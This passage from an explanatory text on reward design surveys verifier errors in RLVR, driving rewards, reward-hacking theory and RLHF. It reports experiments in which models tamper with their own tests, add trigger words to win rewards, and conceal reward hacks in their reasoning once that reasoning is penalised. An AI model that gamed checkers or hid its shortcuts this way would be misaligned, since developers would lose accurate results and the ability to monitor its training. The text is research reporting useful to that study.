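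Partial scores can recover even more information. If a project has ten independent parts and the policy gets each right half the time, it completes the whole project about once in 1,000 attempts, and a single pass-or-fail result carries 0.011 bits. Ten separate checks carry 10 bits, about 900 times as much. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score, but written feedback may help. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), training with critiques of earlier failures needed less than half as many steps to converge. Partial scores, critiques and simulators make learning more efficient by standing in for the final result, but the policy also learns any errors they contain.

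## What happens when the automatic checker makes mistakes?

A checker that tests the finished output avoids the errors of partial scores and simulators, but it still accepts some wrong outputs and rejects some right ones. For example, a program can compile, pass the tests and still be wrong, so a policy can game the reward without tricking the compiler. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies, cites an earlier survey that argued such rewards are impossible to game because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. The effect of a checker's mistakes on training ranges from almost nothing to total failure, and it depends more on the kind of mistake than on how common it is.

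### How often checkers err

Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which are called false negatives. For example, a checker that compares text can reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was the checker's mistake. Over 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In one default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on the kinds of answer it should have handled.

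Xin chose these rewrites to test the checkers, so ordinary outputs probably cause fewer errors. According to *Checking the Checkers*, rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of models' correct mathematics answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

Test suites for code mostly make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong programs, because a short list of inputs can't cover every case. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project wrote about 105 extra tests per task. An untrained starting model wrote programs for these tasks, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Not all of those failing programs were wrong, since some of the extra tests are faulty. Zhang examined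 2,821 programs that had earned a reward during training but failed the extra tests, and 48% contained real mistakes.

Longer programming tasks have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests. This figure doesn't measure how often a policy would write such a repair. Asking a language model to write better tests didn't reliably help, because 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct repair.

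For proofs, the weak point is usually the formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five collections of Lean problems and their later versions, about 10,000 problems in all, for faulty statements. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 of these cases, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The other warnings are unconfirmed, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so neither number is an error rate.

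Some of these faults make a problem impossible. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The statement (n − 1) + 1 = n looks true, but when n is 0 it becomes 1 = 0, so no policy can prove it for every natural number. Other faults make a problem too easy. In one collection, a problem's assumptions contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof passed.

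The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in Lean, since fixed, made some proofs look complete when the kernel hadn't checked them properly. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, relied on this bug.

### How random mistakes scale the signal

The simplest case is a checker that errs at random, regardless of what the output contains. Suppose it accepts a wrong output with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$. If the true pass rate is $p$, the average reward is

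$$p(1-b)+(1-p)a=a+Jp,\qquad J=1-a-b$$

As in an ordinary GRPO step, training subtracts this average from each reward. On average, that leaves

$$\text{right output: }(1-b)-(a+Jp)=J(1-p)$$

$$\text{wrong output: }a-(a+Jp)=-Jp$$

With a perfect checker, these advantages would be $1-p$ and $-p$, so random mistakes multiply both by $J$. This factor, called Youden's index, is the share of correct outputs the checker accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

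With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, the checker accepts 70% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so $J=0.6$. When half the outputs are right, the average advantage is +0.3 for right outputs and −0.3 for wrong ones, instead of +0.5 and −0.5 with a perfect checker. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, training would need about 1.7 times as many steps to make the same progress.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the checker's mistakes more harmful on hard problems. In a large group with a pass rate of 50%, the push toward right outputs falls to 61% of what a perfect checker would give. With a pass rate of 1%, it falls to 19%, because false positives make the rewards vary much more when real successes are rare. At that pass rate, only about one accepted output in 15 is right. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because each wrong output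 has a 10% chance of earning the reward and each right one has a 70% chance.

Rad and colleagues show that the sign of $J$ determines what happens in the long run:

- **Above zero**, accuracy keeps rising, in theory to 100%. A smaller $J$ only makes it rise more slowly.
- **At zero**, the checker accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, so accuracy drifts without improving.
- **Below zero**, wrong outputs earn more than right ones, and accuracy falls towards zero.

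They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped some at random, running each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of validation problems.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
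| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results followed the predicted order. Training with a checker only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that this drop happened partly because outputs grew too long and automatically scored zero, which would have lowered $J$ further.

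The runs were too short to test whether a noisy checker eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The theory predicts that it won't if training includes a KL penalty, because the penalty then balances the weakened reward at a lower accuracy. In other experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the model. In one described in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

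### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

In the two runs at $J=0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation of the rewards may explain the difference. On a problem with a pass rate of 12.8%, a checker with only false negatives accepts about 4% of outputs, while one with only false positives accepts about 74%. Rewards vary less when the checker makes only false negatives, so dividing by their standard deviation gives a larger push toward correct outputs. The push is 2.3 times as large in a very large group and about 1.25 times as large in groups of eight, the size that Rad and colleagues used.

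By the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives when the pass rate is above one half. Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic with random checker mistakes at $J=0.5$. OLMo3-7B ended at 87.4% with false positives and 80.0% with false negatives, while Qwen3-1.7B ended at 82.2% with false positives and 84.1% with false negatives. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more damage than false positives on school-level word problems.

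False positives from real checkers are seldom random, which is the stronger reason to worry about them. If a checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong output, a policy can learn to produce it.

### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random checker mistakes with systematic ones, which depend on what the model's output contains. The task was to add and subtract long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker for this task is easy to write, so they could introduce one mistake at a time and still track the model's true accuracy. OLMo3-7B started at 16.2% accuracy and Qwen3-1.7B at 20.6%.

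| Planted mistake | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% | Normal learning |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 93.0% | 85.2% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite opening word | 54.3% | 64.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output with a certain programming word | 2.0% | 0.6% | Collapse |

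The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format and then improved as usual. This happened even when the checker rejected every answer in English, so that almost no right answer earned a reward at first. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. The OLMo model learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified.

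The near misses caused a plateau because they were easy to produce. By about step 50 the checker accepted nearly every output, so training had almost no differences in reward to learn from. The polite word had a similar effect. The model added it to the start of a normal solution, which then earned the reward whether or not the arithmetic was right.

When the model used the programming word, it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output instead of doing the sum. Training reinforced this habit along with the word, and the model lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

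To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured how often each trigger appeared in the starting model's outputs and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs with the trigger would get from an exact checker. It is positive if those outputs are right more often than others, and negative if they are wrong more often. They then trained OLMo3-7B in 51 separate runs, each with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

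| Share of starting outputs with the phrase | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Phrases that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they did no harm, because the model learned to solve the problems and the phrases disappeared. Phrases that accompanied right answers spread with those answers, however common they were at the start, and accuracy then levelled off.

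How reliably the trigger earns a reward also matters. When the programming word earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. A trigger that always earns a reward is like the safe square in the maze task, because its reward is certain while an honest attempt may fail.

Measuring $J$ at the start of training isn't enough to predict these outcomes, because the error rates change as the policy changes. Suppose a trigger appears in 10% of wrong outputs and the checker makes no other mistakes. Then $J$ is 0.9, which looks excellent. Once every output contains the trigger, the checker accepts every wrong output, and $J$ is 0. A lower error rate can also lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that could earn a reward by accepting near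 misses on only one side of the right answer, but accuracy ended lower than when they accepted both sides. They think the one-sided reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Using an exact checker at one step in ten made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using it at half of the steps. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

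### Exploits of working checkers

Egashira and colleagues planted their mistakes deliberately, but policies have also exploited accidental flaws in checkers. *Checking the Checkers* describes several cases. In one, by Helff and colleagues, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label. The models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A checker that also tested the answer on an equivalent version of the task nearly eliminated the problem.

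The damage can be severe if the policy is able to change the program that scores it. Wu and Tang let a small model, Phi-4-mini, do this on programming problems. Its first attempts to cheat failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. By the end it was cheating in 99.9% of its outputs and solving 1.2% of the problems. A return to cheating was most likely when honest solutions seldom earned a reward.

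Many models never find such a flaw. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. A flaw in a checker therefore does more harm if the starting model already has a tendency to exploit it.

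### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang tested how the natural flaws in a test suite affect training, and registered the main predictions and analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests to reward one copy and the extra tests to reward the other. Zhang repeated this with five random starting conditions, then scored both versions on new tasks using extra tests.

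The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. Based on the statistical analysis, the true difference is likely no more than 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. Two other small models also stayed within that limit.

The model didn't learn to exploit the weak tests more over time, either. False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded programs at both the start and the end. That share didn't grow in longer, 800-step runs with the other two models, though for one of them a modest rise could have gone undetected. Before training, the models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program.

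These results are reassuring, but the experiment was small. On the new MBPP tasks, both versions scored only 2.3 to 2.9 points higher than the starting model, so even a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain. A stronger model, or one trained for much longer, might find exploits that these models couldn't.

Still, the results differ greatly from those of the arithmetic experiments, and the type of flaw may explain why. In the arithmetic experiments, one trick worked on every problem, so each success with it made the model more likely to use it everywhere. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task. A program that mishandles an unusual input may pass the tests for one task, but repeating its mistake doesn't help on the next. When right and wrong programs for the same task both pass, they also earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one.

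### When many problems accept the same mistake

Li, Pandey and Chen (November 2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny language model to multiply single digits. The task had 64 problems and only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of mistakes fixed.

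When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, 16% of rewarded answers were wrong at the end of training, and accuracy was 84.0%.

The cause is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the checker accepts a certain wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems. Whenever the model gives that answer on one of the other 63, it gets no reward, and training makes the answer less likely there and on the problem where the checker accepts it. If the checker accepts the answer on all 64 problems, training on each one makes the answer more likely on the others. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters.

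The figures depend on the training settings. When all problems shared a wrong answer, the final rate of wrong rewarded answers ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, with a median slightly below the starting level. With larger training steps, the rate rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At every step size where training was stable, exploitation was worse with a shared wrong answer than without one, but it didn't always rise above the starting level.

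Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree, and it fits the contrast between the arithmetic experiments and MBPP. It remains a hypothesis for large models, since their experiments used models with about 100,000 parameters. This explanation also affects which checker errors to fix first. In their experiment, two sets of repairs that removed the same number of checker errors produced accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. The most valuable repairs removed mistakes the model made on many problems.

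### Checkers that are too lenient

A checker can also be too generous because it measures only part of what the developer wants. Arunkumar and colleagues studied this with rules that decide whether to allow or block an action by a computer system. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by naming which features of the situation caused it. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered.

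The exact reward gave credit for naming the right features and deducted credit for irrelevant ones. One lenient checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter and the model names those three plus five others. The lenient checker gives full marks. The model has named all the relevant features, but only 3/8 of the features it named are relevant, so its score under the exact reward is 2 × (3/8 × 1)/(3/8 + 1), or about 0.55.

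The policy learned to name too many features. After 150 steps, the lenient checker's score was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. When the policy was trained with the exact reward, the true score rose to 0.87. In ten further runs with other models and settings, training with the lenient checker always did worse than training with the exact reward, and in seven of them the difference was more than two standard errors.

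Another checker looked only at the final decision. The model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so almost every output earned the full reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true score fell slightly, to 0.71. This checker was worse than the lenient one at evaluating explanations, since it didn't distinguish good ones from bad ones at all, but it did less damage because it gave the policy almost nothing to optimize.

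### Testing a checker before training

Developers can find many of these flaws in advance by testing the checker on outputs they already know to be right or wrong. Xin's rewritten answers test for false negatives this way. To find false positives, Ray (2026) used fuzzing in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, automatically generating many altered outputs to see which ones a program handles wrongly. Ray mostly tested small checkers with deliberate bugs, including one for mathematics that accepted 83% of wrong outputs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero.

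In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search over a fixed set of output templates needed at most two tries to find a wrong output that the faulty mathematics checker accepted. The stricter checkers had no false positives in these tests, but the tests covered only the kinds of output that Ray generated.

A low false-positive rate can also be misleading. Ray compared two existing mathematics checkers. One accepted 10 of 60 bad outputs, all of which mentioned the right value without properly giving it as the final answer. The other accepted none, but it could read only 76% of all the outputs, compared with 90% for the first. A checker for structured commands accepted none of 80 bad outputs because it couldn't read any of them. A useful test therefore includes right answers in many formats as well as wrong answers.

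It also helps to test outputs from the starting model before training. Zhang audited each task by drawing 16 programs from this model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed a second, better set. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. The audit requires the better set of tests, which a developer may not have.

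Predicting the effect on training is harder. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each checker pairs of explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one, and whether its scores were too high or too low overall. These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted whether a checker would be exploited, stop providing a signal, slow learning or do no harm, but they didn't reliably predict how large the damage would be. The researchers could also calculate the true score of every explanation, which is rarely possible in practice.

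For proofs, automatic tests can find contradictory assumptions or a counterexample, but they can't show whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to look for mismatches between the two, but still needed people to confirm them.

Tests before training also can't cover behaviour that the policy hasn't yet learned, so a developer has to keep checking during training and can't rely on the reward to find errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that even a complete record of prompts, outputs, rewards and parameter changes can't show whether a checker has accepted wrong outputs. For example, if a checker accepts a set of programs, it returns the same rewards whether all of them are right or a tenth are wrong, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record.

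The proof assumes that only the checker provides information about correctness. A developer can avoid this assumption by having people or a more expensive test examine a sample of the accepted outputs. Moya and colleagues used labels from such audits to correct the training updates. In an experiment with a language model, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

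## Why is it hard to write a reward function for what people want?

When a task has a definite right answer, such as a sum, a developer knows what to test, even if the checker turns out to be faulty. For most of what people want, the developer first has to decide what to test. The written reward is then a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal, and it can train a model toward the wrong behavior even if the program computes it perfectly.

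### A score that isn't the goal

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race, and trained an agent to maximise the score.

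The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

People who try to win the race also score points, because a boat that follows the course hits targets on the way. Scoring well without progressing along the course requires a strategy that few human racers would try. Training makes any high-scoring strategy more common, so a proxy that tracked the goal well in the past may stop doing so once a policy is trained on it.

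DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. A potential-based bonus would have avoided this.

### Paying for partial progress

Irpan describes a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues in which a robot arm had to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. To encourage lifting, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block.

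Rewarding only a finished stack would rule this out, but such rewards are usually sparse. The alternative is to add more terms and adjust their weights. The reward function that Irpan reproduces from the experiment has so many terms that he guesses it took a lot of time to design.

An added term can also create a new problem. Irpan heard second-hand about a researcher who wanted a simulated robot hand to hammer in a nail, and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail, so the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer. The hand then picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. Irpan hadn't seen a video of this but found the story plausible.

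### A metric that misses quality

Even a finished summary is hard to score. Salesforce researchers used ROUGE as a reward, an automatic score that measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. The simplest version counts shared single words. If the person wrote "The council rejected the plan after residents objected," then "The residents rejected the plan after council objected" would get a perfect score, even though it reverses who rejected the plan and who objected.

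| Summary | Words shared, out of 8 | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| After residents objected, the council rejected the plan | 8 | Yes |
| The council objected after residents rejected the plan | 8 | No |
| Councillors turned the proposal down following local complaints | 1 | Yes |

Counting pairs of neighbouring words helps a little, but the false summary still shares four of the seven pairs, and the accurate paraphrase shares none. ROUGE can be useful for comparing systems that were not trained on it, because good summaries often reuse the expected words. One summary from the Salesforce model ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And.", and the researchers chose a different model.

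Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

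If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is only one comparison, but it suggests the penalty on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often. Whether a model mentions shortcuts is a poor proxy for whether it takes them, and training on that proxy also makes the remaining shortcuts harder for a developer to find.

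### Trade-offs that nobody has priced

Driving involves many goals, including making progress, avoiding collisions, obeying the law, saving fuel, and keeping passengers comfortable. A reward function combines them into one number, so it determines how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, whether or not anyone has thought about those trade-offs. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, cite earlier researchers on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The right trade-offs can also vary with the circumstances. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that good driving depends on the region, the weather, and the kind of road.

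Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. One of their tests compares a trip in which the car stays safely parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward.

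The other two failed a stricter test, which finds how much risk a reward function accepts. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip. A car should be indifferent between parking and driving when its chance $p$ of arriving safely satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose parking earns 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns −50. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful trip is $p=5/6$. The car therefore maximizes its expected reward by setting out even if it crashes on almost one trip in six, or about once every 55 kilometres. To require an average of 500,000 kilometres between collisions, the developer would have to set the crash reward to about −500,000.

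Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

Developers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. With a high penalty, a policy that still drives badly would earn the most reward by never moving, like the maze policy that always went to the safe square. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true penalty first, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the policy improves.

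In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind the papers they studied closely. Eight teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of several terms, trained a policy, looked at its behaviour, and changed the weights or terms until the policy was satisfactory.

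This method catches obvious failures, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no loophole in the driving papers as blatant as the boat's. But the method also fits the reward to the conditions of the trials. Designers will probably train the final policy for longer than the trial policies, and may then use it on roads that the trials didn't cover. If they later compare several learning algorithms, the one they used for the trials has an unfair advantage.

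These problems are also hard to spot from the published papers, because only one of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave a full description of the policy's task. The sample is small, with eight teams in one field, but Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is common elsewhere.

They don't object to every adjustment to the reward. If passengers feel sick because the car brakes sharply, the designer has learned that comfort was missing from the reward and should add it. Changing the collision penalty only to make the algorithm learn faster is different, because it changes the task to suit the method.

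### When can one reward stand in for another?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way around. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is safe, because raising it can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1.

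- A proxy that pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable. It ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the latter is worth 2 and the former 1.
- A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen can't reverse any ranking.

The second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time gets a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Training that moved the robot from cleaning both rooms this way to cleaning only the attic would raise the proxy reward and almost halve the true reward.

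Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can give its actions any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy does each thing, so if the proxy's weights differ from the true ones, some policy can do slightly less of what the proxy rewards and much more of what it undervalues. The result still holds among policies that score close to the proxy's maximum.

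If the true reward includes everything people care about, a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes is a hackable proxy for the true reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a reward must therefore either express broad human values, which may be intractable, or risk being hacked.

However, Skalse and colleagues also call their definition of a hackable reward arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't come across a policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. A hackable reward may therefore never lead to hacking in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

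*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and optimising it counts as hacking only if the true reward ends up worse than under that policy. Suppose the base policy is the robot with a true value of 1.9. Maximising the attic-and-bedroom proxy gives a true value of at least 2, which is an improvement, but maximising the attic-only proxy can give as little as 1, which is hacking.

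Both definitions give a developer a reason to limit how far training moves the policy, for example with a KL penalty.

### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

Skalse and colleagues assume that a true reward function exists. Such a function always exists for a single desired behaviour, because in principle some reward makes that behaviour the best. But Abel and colleagues prove that there are other goals that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier.

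Suppose a robot serves two guests and should bring them different drinks. Tea for Ann and coffee for Ben is fine, and so is the reverse. Let $t_A$ and $c_A$ be the rewards for bringing Ann tea and coffee, and $t_B$ and $c_B$ the rewards for Ben. The two good outcomes earn $t_A+c_B$ and $c_A+t_B$, and the two bad ones earn $t_A+t_B$ and $c_A+c_B$. But

$$(t_A+c_B)+(c_A+t_B)=(t_A+t_B)+(c_A+c_B)$$

The two good outcomes together earn exactly as much as the two bad ones, so no choice of the four numbers makes both good outcomes earn more than either bad one. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this problem, and also give the example of a robot on a grid that should pick any direction and keep moving in it. A reward that makes all four directions equally good also makes zigzagging equally good.

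Such goals also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a reward can express three kinds of goal, including those with several objectives and those that involve an attitude to risk.

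The drinks problem disappears if the robot keeps a record of what it brought Ann and the reward for serving Ben depends on that record. A checker that scores a language model's complete output can also compare one part of the output with another, so this limit matters less for RLVR than for a robot that gets a reward at each step. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes rewards that depend on history harder to learn from.

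Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the designer has to supply the acceptable policies and a full description of the environment. And even when a goal has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Developers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. Suppose someone tests a cleaning robot in a flat with no wet paint, so the reward includes no penalty for stepping in it. In the next flat, the shortest route crosses a freshly painted floor, and the robot loses no reward by taking it.

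Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about the goal and not as the goal itself. It assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the test environment:

$$P(\text{written reward}\mid\text{true goal})\propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here $V$ measures how well the resulting behaviour serves the true goal in the test environment, and $\beta$ how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal.

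Suppose the true penalty for crossing wet paint is either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the penalty for a detour is 1. The designer could have written a penalty of 10 for paint, but didn't. The robot's conclusion from this should depend on the test flat.

- **The test flat had no wet paint.** The penalty would have made no difference there, so leaving it out says nothing about the true cost. The expected cost of crossing is still 5, and the robot should take the detour.
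- **The test flat had wet paint on the shortest route.** With $\beta=0.5$, a designer who minded would have left out the penalty only 1.1% of the time, compared with 62% for one who didn't. The probability that paint matters falls to 1.7%, the expected cost of crossing is 0.17, and the robot should go straight across.

The method only protects against omissions the robot can represent. The robot has to distinguish wet paint from an ordinary floor, and somebody has to include "paint matters" among its possible goals. A robot that treats everything unfamiliar as possibly harmful may also be too cautious to be useful.

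### When the outcome is the goal

Some tasks mostly avoid these problems. Irpan calls Atari a good benchmark partly because the aim in every game is to maximise the score, so researchers don't have to design a reward. In chess, a reward for winning expresses the goal completely. In theorem proving, so does a reward for a valid proof, as long as the formal statement is the intended one.

CoastRunners also has a score, and the circling boat would have been a success for someone who wanted the most points. The reward was wrong only because the researchers wanted the boat to race. They could have specified that almost as easily. Irpan suggests a reward of 1 for finishing within a set time and 0 otherwise, but that is much harder for an untrained agent to learn from. He thinks writing a reward is easy, and the real difficulty is writing one that is both right and learnable.

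Pretraining has eased that difficulty for language models, but it doesn't give developers a formula for a good summary, or for how many minutes a passenger must save to justify a slightly higher risk of a crash.

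## How are people's comparisons turned into a reward?

A person who can't write a formula for a good backflip can still say which of two attempts looks better. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used such comparisons to train policies on much harder tasks than earlier researchers had managed with human feedback. They trained a second network to predict which behaviour the person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward, because a policy may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score.

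### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time.

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The second network, the reward model, trains on the choices collected so far and learns to give higher scores to the behaviour people pick.

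New clips come from the current policy throughout training, so the comparisons cover its latest behavior. Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the method. The researchers told them to pick the clip where better things happened and to ignore how the policy had got into that situation. Atari games show the score on the screen, so the researchers blacked it out to stop the reward model from reading it.

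To learn more from each answer, they trained three reward models on different samples of people's choices, then asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This improved results on some tasks but worsened them on others.

### From choices to scores

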